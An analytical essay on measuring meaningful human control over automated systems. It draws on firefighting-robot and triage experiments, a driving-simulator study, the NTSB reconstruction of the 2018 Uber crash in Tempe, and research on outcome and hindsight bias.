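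Participants had some reason to trust the robots. The researchers believe that participants rated the robots highly partly because the robots consistently followed the guidelines and rescued victims. On a scale from zero to seven, the more autonomous robot averaged 5.65 for capacity and 5.44 for morality. Good outcomes may therefore have made people less inclined to intervene. If so, a robot could build a long record of successful rescues while its operator checks it less and less.

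How much this reduces control depends on how much of the operator's own thinking the trust replaced. One operator may have considered the victims and concluded that the robot would decide well, while another may have stopped reading after the robot's third good decision. Both might tell an interviewer that they trusted the robot, so the interviewer needs to ask what they knew about each decision. The researchers think participants struggled to act on their responsibility, but some may have thought about it and delegated deliberately.

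Participants who took decisions back gave more varied reasons. Some mentioned the safety of the task or doubts about the robot's abilities. One, who had received only the basic explanation, did not understand how the robot calculated sensitivity, so judged each situation independently. Five of those who had seen possible consequences mentioned human control and responsibility, compared with four who had seen the technical chart and none who had received the basic explanation. These numbers are too small to establish much, but they fit the finding that people stepped in more often when the robot described what might happen.

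If an operator ignores messages because they trust a robot that is usually right, sending fewer messages would not help, and more practice with a reliable robot could make the problem worse. Practice with a robot that sometimes fails would be more useful, provided the failures resemble those the brigade expects.

### Why the experiment illustrates the gap without proving it

The results illustrate how a team can save nearly everybody while its operator seldom steps in. They are much weaker evidence that outcomes and control are unrelated in general, mainly because the researchers designed the tasks so that outcomes would hardly vary. They wanted the tasks to be challenging but achievable, and tested them extensively because low or widely differing rescue rates might have influenced how much people trusted the robots. This was sensible in a study of trust and explanations. But if nearly every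 team rescues nearly everyone, the number of survivors cannot differ much between robots, however much control their operators have.

Firefighters in the simulation also always turned back when a participant sent them into excessive danger, so a reckless order could not kill them. In a simulation where bad decisions did more harm, participants who paid little attention might have lost more victims or colleagues, and survivor counts would then have been better evidence of control.

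The 27 percent is not an estimate of what a trained operator would do, because recruitment did not target firefighters. Of the 72 participants, 51 were between 25 and 34 years old, and 44 had a master's degree as their highest qualification. Firefighters might have recognised sensitive decisions more readily and taken back more of them, or they might equally have recognised that the robot was following the guidelines and left it alone.

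The difference between the control scores is also small, at 3.7 percentage points. That is about a third of a standard deviation, which was 12 points for the more autonomous robot and 10.5 for the other. The difference is statistically significant, but many participants may have had as much control over one robot as over the other. The robots divided the decisions very differently, so either the division matters less than one would expect or the score does not capture it well.

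Finally, the 27 percent figure depends on the point at which intervening starts to count as correct. The researchers set this point at 4.2 because that was where people began to feel uncomfortable with a machine deciding. But discomfort is not the same as a moral need for a human decision. A participant who was comfortable with the robot deciding at 4.5, and so let it decide, was scored as missing an intervention.

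The more autonomous robot handed every decision above 5.0 to the participants, so they were not ignoring the most sensitive decisions in the simulation. All the misses concerned decisions between 4.2 and 5.0, close to the point where opinions divided. The researchers expect that a different threshold would have changed their results little, because the threshold affected only one of the five measures. That is plausible for the control scores, but the 27 percent could change more, because the threshold determines which decisions are included in that average.

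### When the human's action decides the outcome

A driving experiment avoided one of these weaknesses. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) followed the firefighting study in combining behaviour with people's own reports. Twenty-four drivers in a simulator overtook slower traffic on a country road while a partly automated car helped to steer. On every automated run, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and, without warning, headed for a collision that only the driver could prevent. The automation therefore could not have produced a good outcome, whereas in the office fire it could have.

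The drivers tried two ways of sharing the steering with the automation. In one, both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other, the automation gave up control when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough and took it back after the driver relaxed. Continuous sharing produced faster reactions and left more time before a possible collision with the motorcyclist.

After each run, drivers rated whether they had had sufficient control, how responsible they felt, and how well they and the car had understood each other. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and found only one, which was that drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the automation pushed against each other. The shortest time to collision, the measure closest to an outcome, showed no detectable relationship with the feeling of sufficient control.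 Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what was expected.

One explanation is that drivers who felt in control became complacent. George and colleagues doubt this, because drivers reacted faster and felt more control when they shared the steering continuously. But their analysis adjusted for the kind of steering, so complacency could still explain the pattern within each kind. They suggest instead that a late reaction requires a larger correction, and that people feel more in control when they take larger actions. If so, a driver who narrowly avoids the motorcyclist could feel more in control than one who steers gently around the motorcyclist in good time.

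George and colleagues tested only 24 drivers, all aged between 23 and 36, and present their results as preliminary. The links they did not find may exist but have been too weak to detect in such a small sample. The researchers also compared behaviour with how much control people *felt*, which may differ from how much they had. The car followed a path recorded in advance and did not adapt to the driver, so drivers who felt understood most likely did so because the path happened to suit them and the wheel did not resist. An operator who reports after a fire that the robot responded to their intentions could be mistaken in the same way, so the interviewer would have to check the report against what the robot's software could respond to.

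## Following the guidelines as a sign of control: the triage experiments

The number of rescues hardly varied in the simulated office fire. Outcomes vary more in triage, where people must decide which patients get care when there isn't enough for everyone. Two Dutch triage experiments are therefore a better test of whether good outcomes and human control go together. In both, people and software agents allocated a hospital's last beds during a simulated pandemic.

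The case for judging control by outcomes is stronger than examples of lucky robots suggest. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) draws on a psychological theory in which controlling something means achieving a goal despite disturbances. A driver who keeps a car in its lane through gusts of wind is controlling it, and an observer can see this from the car's path. Similarly, if a team keeps following the triage guidelines while beds run out and sicker patients arrive, the doctor in charge is probably controlling it. An outsider can check whether the team follows the guidelines without relying on the doctor's report of feeling in control. An authority that makes a doctor responsible for following its guidelines also presumably cares whether the team follows them.

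The comparison with driving also shows a weakness in the argument. A car with a lane-keeping system may stay in its lane while the driver is asleep. To find out who is steering, an observer would have to see whether the car changes course when the driver wants it to.

### Three components and their judges

In 2021, Van der Waa and colleagues proposed three measurable components of meaningful human control, which their research group developed further in the 2025 paper.

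| Component | What it concerns | Measure in the 2025 paper | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced control | Whether the human felt in control | Four questionnaire statements, and contentment with four randomly chosen decisions | The participant |
| Compliance with guidelines ("normative control") | Whether the team followed rules issued by an authority | Share of 16 decisions that complied | One ambulance nurse |
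| Agreement with the human's values ("moral control") | Whether the team acted as the human thinks right | Average score between −1 and 1 over 16 decisions | A formula, using the participant's earlier answers |

The guidelines do not settle every case, so the human's values have to supplement them. For example, if the guidelines favour younger patients over older ones and fit patients over unfit ones, they do not determine who should get a bed that both a fit older patient and an unfit younger one need.

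In 2021, the researchers suggested asking people afterwards whether they found the team's behaviour ethically appropriate. For the 2025 paper, they instead asked participants about their values before the team started work. For example, participants said whether age should matter when intensive care beds are scarce and, if so, whether people under 60 should get higher or lower priority. Asking beforehand is a better test of control, because people asked afterwards may simply approve of whatever the team did.

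### Seven health professionals

Seven health professionals took part in the 2021 study. Three worked in hospitals and four had experience of triage as volunteers. Playing the doctor, they sent each of 16 fictitious patients to intensive care, to a hospital ward or home, while the health of those still waiting got worse. They did one round alone and then worked with three agents, always in this order:

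- The *advising agent* recommended care for each patient and estimated the chances of survival, and the human decided.
- The *dividing agent* shared out the patients by dynamic task allocation, as the firefighting robots did with their decisions.
- The *instructed agent* decided about every patient by itself, using the human's answers to earlier questions about values. The human watched but could not overrule it.

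The professionals thought aloud as they worked, then rated eight statements about their experience of control and discussed their ratings in an interview. Six statements covered how hard it was to keep an overview, time pressure, responsibility for the patients, inconclusive guidelines, decisions they would not want to make in real life, and discomfort. The other two covered whether their decisions had led to a good division of care. Van der Waa and colleagues used the ratings to start a conversation and did not consider them a validated measure.

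With the advising agent, the professionals felt adequately in control and thought their decisions followed the guidelines and their own values. With the dividing agent, they valued being able to overrule it, but most found it hard to keep an overview, partly because the agent could fill the last bed while they were considering another patient. They felt they had no control over the instructed agent and felt less responsible for what it did.

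Nobody independently checked the professionals' decisions against the guidelines, so the study is evidence only about how much control they felt they had. It also gives a reason to distrust that feeling. The professionals felt most in control when working with the agent that advised them, but many changed their minds when its advice differed from their decisions, because they assumed that it represented what doctors in general would do. One said, "All those other doctors probably know best." The researchers had actually built the advice from the choices of ten non-experts.

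### When the effects of control come late

Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that people feel more in control when they see the effects of their actions quickly. Reassigning a patient from the dividing agent has an immediate effect, while answering questions about values affects decisions only later. None of the seven felt they had exercised control by answering the questions, even though some noticed that the agent was following their answers.

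The instructed agent gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones or 1 for mild ones. The human's answers about age, profession, gender and family could each add or subtract a quarter of a point. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home. A patient with average symptoms could therefore score anywhere from 1 to 3 and end up in any of the three places, depending on the human's answers.

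*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give to a computer, which may explain why people did not feel they had this influence. More generally, according to *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), how much agency people feel is not a reliable guide to how much they contributed.

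But delay may not be the main reason for the professionals' discomfort. The instructed agent also worked faster than they could follow and gave them no way to overrule it, and they all used it last. Six of the seven liked it least because they could not directly influence its decisions. The seventh preferred it, but only if the human could overrule it. An experiment to isolate the effect of delay would provide an override in every round and vary only the time before an instruction took effect.

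Suppose a brigade used experienced control to check whether good outcomes were due to its operators. An officer who sets the robot's threshold before the mission influences every allocation, but might report little control because the effects come later. An operator who follows bad advice might report a lot of control. The brigade could then wrongly dismiss the officer's contribution and credit the operator.

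A low rating can still be a warning, because people who do not feel in control may not feel responsible either. If everyone who instructed a robot regards its decisions as the robot's own, nobody meets the tracing condition, even if the robot follows their instructions perfectly.

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that agents could explain the delayed consequences of an instruction, for instance by simulating how they would act on it. A doctor could then correct a bad instruction before any patient arrived, which would increase actual as well as experienced control. Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting robot also described possible consequences, but it did so for single decisions during the mission.

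### Twenty-one people without medical training

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested the same three designs in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would have to ration beds. The 21 participants were aged 19 to 47, had a higher education and did not work or study in medicine. Each first did triage alone, then worked with the three agents in random order. Each round had 16 new patients, three intensive care beds and six ward beds.

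To provide a standard for compliance, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience marked beforehand, for each of the 64 patients, which of the three kinds of care would comply with a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines.

| Measure | Result | Test across the four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced control: questionnaire | No detectable difference | χ²(3) = 6.17, 19 people |
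| Experienced control: contentment with decisions | No detectable difference | χ²(3) = 3.74, 21 people |
| Compliance with guidelines | Highest with the dividing agent, then the advising agent; lowest alone | *F*(3, 60) = 18.79, *p* < 0.05 |
| Agreement with values | Close to zero in every round | *F*(3, 18) = 2.49, *p* = 0.09 |
| Surviving patients | Most with the advising and dividing agents | *F*(3, 18) = 33.7, *p* < 0.01 |

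The χ² and *F* statistics are larger when the rounds differ more consistently, and *p* is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the kind of team had no effect. Here, χ² must exceed about 7.8 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Compliance averaged only 54 percent, partly because the nurse judged each patient without considering how many beds were free. If six patients in a round needed intensive care under the guidelines and no bed became free, three of them would have to go without. Even a perfect doctor could then comply in at most 13 of 16 cases, or 81 percent.

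According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control with the advising and dividing agents. Those designs did allow more control, since participants could not step in once the instructed agent had started. But participants' ratings of how much control they experienced did not differ significantly between the agents. With 19 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so the result does not show that they felt equally in control.

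The researchers conclude that their measures of experienced control were sensitive to the team's design, but they base this largely on answers to other questions. Participants found the instructed agent less believable, liked the task less when working with it and reported a lower *moral load*, meaning that moral choices weighed on them less. The moral load questions closely match four of the eight statements that the 2021 study used to explore control, including those about responsibility and discomfort. Whether the questionnaire detected a difference in experienced control therefore depends partly on which statements are counted as measures of control.

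Agreement with values was the least successful measure. The average scores were −0.02 when participants worked alone, 0.12 with the advising agent, −0.22 with the dividing agent and −0.14 with the instructed agent, and overall they did not differ significantly from zero. The instructed agent had the participant's stated values built in, so its score should have been clearly positive if the measure worked.

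Van den Bosch and colleagues blame their questions about values, which they think were too direct to prompt deep reflection. The scoring may also have contributed, because the scores depend heavily on how ill the patients are. If a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient home counted as −1, even if the patient's symptoms were so mild that nobody would have wanted to give them a bed.

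### Whether compliance and control rose together

Among the three rounds with an agent, compliance with the guidelines was higher in the two that let the human intervene. This is the best evidence in the triage experiments for treating compliance as a sign of control, because the researchers knew from the design which rounds allowed intervention and didn't have to rely on how participants said they felt. More patients also survived in those two rounds.

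The round without an agent does not fit this pattern. Participants working alone made every decision themselves, yet they complied least, although the experiment detected no difference between them and the instructed agent. Inexperience may explain the result, since they were beginners at a difficult task and had less practice in this round, which everybody did first. If so, compliance measures skill and practice as well as control.

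The agents may also have caused the improvement. The dividing agent made some of the decisions, and the researchers do not report compliance separately for the agent's patients and the human's.

The instructed agent's lower compliance score is also ambiguous. If a participant had a preference about age or profession, the agent followed it instead of the guideline, so it could lose points for doing what the participant wanted. This cannot fully explain the lower score, because the dividing agent used the same values and complied most. But it shows that compliance with the guideline can conflict with responsiveness to the human.

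Experienced control and compliance could be unrelated in individual people even if their averages had risen together. Within each design, those who felt most in control might have complied least. Van den Bosch and colleagues compared designs and do not report correlations between the components within participants. Most participants rated their control and received a compliance score in all four rounds, so the data could be used to test whether the same person complied more in the rounds in which they felt more in control.

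Comparing averages alone is a weak test because there are only three agent designs. Average contentment was lowest with the instructed agent, which also had the lowest compliance. Even if the two measures were unrelated, the same design would come last on both one time in three.

### Why compliance is a weak measure

The researchers warn against relying on compliance. A system might follow the norms by coincidence, without deliberate human control, so they call compliance "a weak measure, correlating with, but not perfectly indicating normative control". Even the correlation is an assumption, because the experiment did not measure normative control separately from compliance.

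They add that systematic and sustained compliance generally demonstrates normative control, especially when there is other evidence, such as the participant's explanations. Sustained compliance makes luck an unlikely explanation, but reliable software could also produce it. The participant's explanations are more useful here, since a doctor who can say why a patient went to the ward, and what would have changed the decision, has at least thought about it.

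Measuring control by compliance can also penalize people for exercising it. According to Van den Bosch and colleagues, many participants sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed for somebody sicker. This breaks the guideline for one patient to serve its purpose for the whole group, but it was still a breach by the nurse's standard. The researchers later concede that they could not tell from their design whether participants really used this strategy or whether it worked. They could have asked medical experts to judge each decision in context, but that would have taken far more work.

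A stronger test would change the human's instructions while keeping the patients the same. The 2025 paper includes a worked example of a 62-year-old nurse, married, with moderate symptoms and low fitness. If the participant wants to favour older people, women, married people and care workers, the agent gives her a score of 2.6 and sends her to the ward. With the opposite preferences, the same formula gives 1.2 and the agent sends her home. The change shows that the agent responds to the participant's stated values, which compliant decisions alone could not show, however many there were.

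### A well-behaved agent and a complacent human

Van der Waa and colleagues hold that a team can still be under meaningful human control when its agents do all the acting, if its behaviour fits the guidelines and the human's values and the human feels in control. They give the example of people who instruct the agents in advance and then confirm that the team acts as instructed.

Suppose an operator answers a few questions about values, sends the robot into a fire and ignores it until it comes out. The robot follows the guidelines, and the operator approves of what it did. On the four statements that Van den Bosch and colleagues used, the operator could truthfully report no difficulty keeping an overview, no time pressure and good decisions. The operator would therefore pass on all three components despite being complacent.

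Attentive operators might score worse on statements about overview and time pressure than operators who check the agent less. In the 2021 study, five professionals found it hard to keep an overview with the dividing agent because they felt they had to monitor its patients as well as their own. Two others relied on the agent because they had noticed that it followed their values, and felt no such pressure.

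The components are also less independent than they look. Two of the four statements concern whether the human made appropriate decisions or achieved a good distribution of care. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that someone with little or no control over the agent could still agree that care was well distributed. A competent agent can therefore improve the team's compliance, the human's approval of the agent's behaviour and the rating of experienced control together.

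People can feel in control without exercising control, so the feeling does not show that they are ready to step in. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of an AI agent for spreadsheets, participants said that features for steering the agent gave them a sense of control, but they almost never used those features.

People often fail to correct bad advice. Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, gave some participants a sound advising agent and others a biased one. Their exploratory results suggest that people may not have enough control to correct the bias. Van der Stigchel's master's thesis on the same question, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), concluded more firmly that participants were not resilient to the bias. Medical expertise does not solve the problem. In *Do as AI say*, physicians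 at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they believed it came from an AI system or from a person. If the advice had been good, the same uncritical people could have made decisions that followed the guidelines and looked as if they were in control.

The professionals in 2021 felt no control over the instructed agent, so their team would arguably have failed the test even though the agent behaved well. But this depends on people noticing that they lack control, and a complacent operator may not. The example of people who "establish" that the team acts as instructed suggests a better safeguard, which is to require that someone has checked. This would exclude the operator reading the football results, but none of the three components measures it.

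Still, control doesn't require constant attention. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out that a guided torpedo carries out a decision people made before launching it. Deciding in advance gives people more time to think, but they know less about the situation the machine will encounter.

Instructions also don't cover every case. In the 2021 study, two patients sometimes had the same score when only one bed was free. The dividing agent passed the choice to the human, while the instructed agent gave the bed to whichever patient came first. Giving the bed to either patient might comply with the guidelines and fit the doctor's values, so neither measure would show that the doctor hadn't made the choice.

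Van Diggelen and colleagues keep experienced control and agreement with values from the 2021 list of measures, but use *moral ability* instead of compliance with guidelines. Moral ability means that the person had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decisions and understand their moral complications. Someone who gives instructions in advance must be able to predict accurately enough what moral situations the machine will face. An operator who had studied the building and the robot's rules beforehand might meet this requirement even while reading the football results, but one who had only filled in the questionnaire would not.

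## Reasoning back from a crash, and how knowing the outcome biases judgement

The patients in the triage experiments were fictitious, so a poor decision harmed nobody. When a real system kills someone, the death alone does little to show that nobody was in control, although people may reason that way. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows this.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Uber was testing an automated driving system, which was driving the car at the time. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

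### The last six seconds

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. It classified her first as a vehicle, then alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and later switched to "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed the system to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

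At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software first predicted a collision that it could not steer around. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second in such situations, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent manoeuvre. The delay gave the operator a chance to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. After that second, the strongest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The system instead sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

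The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### What the death established and what other evidence established

The death shows that neither the system nor the operator prevented the collision. An inattentive operator, failed brakes, or a pedestrian who stepped out too late for anyone to stop could each explain that. The NTSB needed separate evidence to tell these possibilities apart.

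| Question about control | What the collision alone shows | What answered the question |
|---|---|---|
| Could the operator take over? | Nothing | Steering, braking or accelerating switched the system off at once. She had taken over within three seconds of an alert earlier in the trip. |
| Was she watching the road? | Grounds for suspicion | Cabin video: she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. |
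| Could an attentive person have prevented the crash? | Nothing | Sight tests at the site, braking tests and the car's position log |
| Did she know how the system worked? | Nothing | Training records and interviews |
| Did the system respond to the pedestrian? | It did not avoid her | The software's log of classifications and predicted paths |
| Did Uber supervise its operators? | Nothing | Company policies, and records of how seldom managers watched the videos |

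When the system first detected the pedestrian, the car was still in a bend, and even a careful driver might not have been looking towards her. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact. Stopping from 44 miles per hour would have taken 2.1 seconds, so a driver who braked as hard as possible within about 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. If there had been only half a second, the death would have been almost no evidence about the operator.

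In the four seconds before the alert sounded, the car slowed from about 45 to about 41 miles per hour for a right turn at the next junction. An investigator who had no access to the software could have mistaken this for a response to the pedestrian.

The operator's own account was also unreliable. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that operators use to report events to Uber. The tablet had recorded no interaction, and a streaming company's records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip. She may have been protecting herself, or she may have misremembered. Verhagen and colleagues sensibly propose interviewing operators after each simulation, but an operator who has just been involved in a death has much more reason to give a favourable account, so investigators have to check it against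 the logs.

Sterz and colleagues say a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively: causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The Tempe operator had the causal power. She understood the system but did not know about the pedestrian, because she was not looking. Her self-control is harder to assess. She chose to stream a show although Uber banned phone use, but the NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop checking a system that seldom fails. Lacking any one of the four would have led to the same death.

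### Applying tracking and tracing to crashes

In *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) applied the two conditions for meaningful human control to the Tempe crash and to two crashes of partly automated Teslas, one into a truck's trailer in Florida and one into a parked police car in California. They argue that in each case there were moral, social and legal reasons for the car to brake or swerve. Because it did neither adequately, it failed to track those reasons and was not under meaningful human control.

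The missing manoeuvre alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, because even a car that tracked every relevant reason would hit somebody who stepped out too close to avoid. The Tempe software is much stronger evidence, because it shows what the car would have done in other circumstances. The software could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but not to one elsewhere. The reason not to run someone over is the same in both places, so the software was insensitive to that reason away from crosswalks, even when nobody happened to be crossing.

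The Tempe car did track some human reasons. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) divides the reasons a system can track into moral, strategic, tactical and operational levels. A strategic reason might be to get home, and a tactical one to overtake. The car followed its test route and slowed for its turn as planned. Even the one-second pause served a purpose, because its developers wanted to avoid dangerous reactions to false alarms. The car failed to respond to the reason that mattered most, but calling it "out of control" overlooks how closely it followed the rest of its design.

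Calvert and colleagues doubted that the drivers had enough training and knowledge to meet the tracing condition. They were working from the NTSB's preliminary findings, and the final report removes part of that doubt for Tempe. The operator had completed a three-week course that included practice with motorised dummies standing in for jaywalking pedestrians, and the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor. Calvert and colleagues also state that she braked less than a second before the collision, but the log in the final report shows that she braked after it.

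Their other doubt still holds. They define the system as the car and driver together, and they argue that drivers cannot properly judge their own ability to react, because people whose only task is monitoring become less aware of their surroundings. On that definition, somebody who understands the software but overestimates human vigilance does not fully understand the system. This may apply to Uber's managers as well as to the operator, since the NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency. If nobody at Uber understood the system, the crash involved a failure of tracing that better training in the software would not have fixed.

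George and colleagues object that analyses of this kind miss the details of how driver and machine interact in real time. The objection is weaker for Tempe than for most crashes, because the cabin camera recorded the operator glancing down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash, seven times for at least three seconds. But the video shows only where she looked, not what she expected the car to do or how she would have handled the wheel if she had seen the pedestrian in time.

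### Trips that nobody investigates

About 23.5 minutes before the crash, on her first lap of the route, the operator travelled the same section of road and looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at the speed limit to cover about a third of a mile. Her last glance down before the crash lasted about five seconds, so her supervision had been worse on the lap that ended safely.

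The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had never reprimanded her, and it had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Judged by results, she was excellent at her job until the crash at 9:58 that evening. She may have been attentive on most of those trips, but nobody knows, because investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever watched the videos of her.

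Uber's records have the same problem on a larger scale. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. They usually watched a video only after someone reported a possible offence, and they kept a record only if the video showed one. The 18 offences could therefore have come from 20 checks or 2,000, so they are weak evidence of how often operators looked at their phones.

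An invented example shows how studying only crashes affects the evidence. Suppose operators are inattentive on 10,000 of 100,000 trips, and 1 in 1,000 inattentive trips ends in a crash, compared with 1 in 10,000 attentive trips.

| | Trips | Crashes | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive operator | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
| Attentive operator | 90,000 | 9 | 89,991 |

An investigator of all 19 crashes will find that the operator was inattentive in 53 percent of them, although operators were inattentive on only 10 percent of trips. The investigator cannot calculate from the crashes alone that inattention makes a crash ten times as likely, because that requires knowing how many trips had attentive operators and how many had inattentive ones. Of the 10,000 trips with poor control, 9,990 end without a crash, so nobody will notice them.

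A better machine would have hidden the problem in Tempe too. The Volvo had a factory-fitted system that could brake for pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its system active and the driver doing nothing. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally. If the results are roughly right, the operator could have watched her show just as she did, and the trip would probably have been her 74th without incident.

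Uneventful trips can also encourage people to reduce control. Uber originally put two people in each car, but switched to one in the autumn of 2017. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second person partly because everything was going well. Uber described the change as an operational decision that allowed it to run more cars, after a new tablet had simplified the second person's task. If Landsberg is right, Uber treated good outcomes as evidence that it had more control than it needed.

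The remedy is to examine trips regardless of how they end. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. A fire brigade could similarly review a random sample of missions, including those in which everybody survived.

Expert opinion can also cover uneventful driving, though less rigorously. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop at which 11 participants from research, industry and government agreed that drivers' control over partly automated cars is often not meaningful. The participants thought that many drivers trust the car too much, misunderstand their own role or do not know which mode the car is in, but they did not measure how common these problems are.

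### Giving every driver the same failure

An experiment can avoid the selection problem. In George and colleagues' driving simulator, the automation silently failed in every automated run, and the researchers recorded all 24 drivers whether or not they came close to a crash. Each person drove once by hand and eight times with the automation, four times for each of the two ways of sharing the steering, so there were 192 runs in which the car headed for a motorcyclist. The drivers could steer but not brake, and each run took just under two minutes.

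The researchers measured how close each run came to a crash by its shortest *time to collision*, the time left before the car would hit the motorcyclist if neither changed course. This is more informative than a count of crashes because it also distinguishes narrow escapes from comfortable ones.

| Measure | With continuous sharing, compared with handing control back and forth | Link with the drivers' ratings |
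|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter by 1.33 standard deviations | Slower drivers felt *more* in control |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer by 0.35 | No detectable link with feeling in control |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower by 0.57 | No detectable link with feeling in control |
| Number of times the driver took over | Higher by 1.37 | No detectable link with feeling responsible |

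The drivers also tended to feel more in control with continuous sharing, so a manufacturer might reasonably use ratings as one guide when choosing between designs. But given the missing links in the table, it is unwise to infer from one driver's rating how well that driver did.

Ratings of responsibility were high under both designs and did not differ significantly between them. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the automation might fail and that they had to intervene. George and colleagues suggest that these instructions were enough to make drivers feel responsible, even where the system's limitations may have made it hard for them to fulfil that responsibility. One participant felt less responsible when the steering forced certain moves, and also when the car could have finished the manoeuvre alone.

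The same people reacted very differently depending on how the wheel worked, which an investigation of one driver in one car could not show. A slow reaction at a real crash may therefore partly reflect the design. But the experiment cannot reproduce what happened to the operator in Tempe. Its participants drove for about 14 minutes in the main runs, expected trouble and met it every time, whereas she had months of experience with a car that usually coped. Crash reports and simulators each provide evidence the other lacks, but random checks on ordinary trips are still needed.

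### How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

Anyone who judges control after a crash already knows the outcome. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested the effect of such knowledge in five studies with students. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The man survives in one version and dies in another. Participants rated the decision on a seven-point scale from clearly correct to inexcusable.

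The physician knew the same facts in both versions, and so did the participants, but the participants rated the decision as better when the patient lived. This pattern is called *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey also found it with gambles for money and in ratings of the decision-maker's competence. The participants they asked about it said they should not take outcomes into account, but they did so anyway.

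An outcome can be legitimate evidence when the judge knows less than the person who decided. If a patient dies, the physician may have overlooked something that the file does not mention. Baron and Hershey excluded this possibility by giving participants everything the physician knew. An inspector at a real fire rarely has that much information, so a death may justify somewhat less confidence in the operator. How much less depends on how often deaths occur under good control. The inspector is biased if he or she lowers the rating by more than that, or lowers it again because of the death when the logs already show whether the operator was in control.

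*Hindsight bias* makes an event seem more predictable once people know that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people accounts of historical events with different endings. People who had read a particular ending thought it had been more likely all along. Hindsight bias distorts what a judge thinks an operator could have foreseen, whereas outcome bias can distort the judgement even when the judge has been told the odds.

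Landsberg's statement calls the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable". Some of his evidence was available before the crash. Nearly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happened in the dark and more than 70 percent between intersections, Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and researchers had been writing about complacency for decades. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and records for that stretch of road showed no pedestrian injured or killed in ten years. Someone could have predicted that such a crash would happen eventually, but not on this trip, and Landsberg makes an exception for "the exact time and place". A fair judge of the operator would consider the risk she took whenever she looked down, which was just as real during the 26.5 seconds she looked down without a crash.

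Knowing that a car crashed can lead people to opposite conclusions about control. One observer reasons that the car was out of control, while another blames the driver, which makes sense only if the driver could have done something. People blame drivers of partly automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided, according to 2022 research by Niek Beckers and others that George and colleagues cite. These people overestimate how much control the driver had.

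People who oversee a machine may misjudge themselves in a similar way. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system narrowed the choice of responses to six, four, two or one, and in the first nine situations it left the correct response available. In the tenth, every response led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated their moral responsibility.

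Participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and there was no detectable difference among those three groups. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so if participants had that crash in mind, those with several options felt more responsible because they seemed to have had a choice. Their ratings may also have reflected the earlier situations, in which they did have a real choice.

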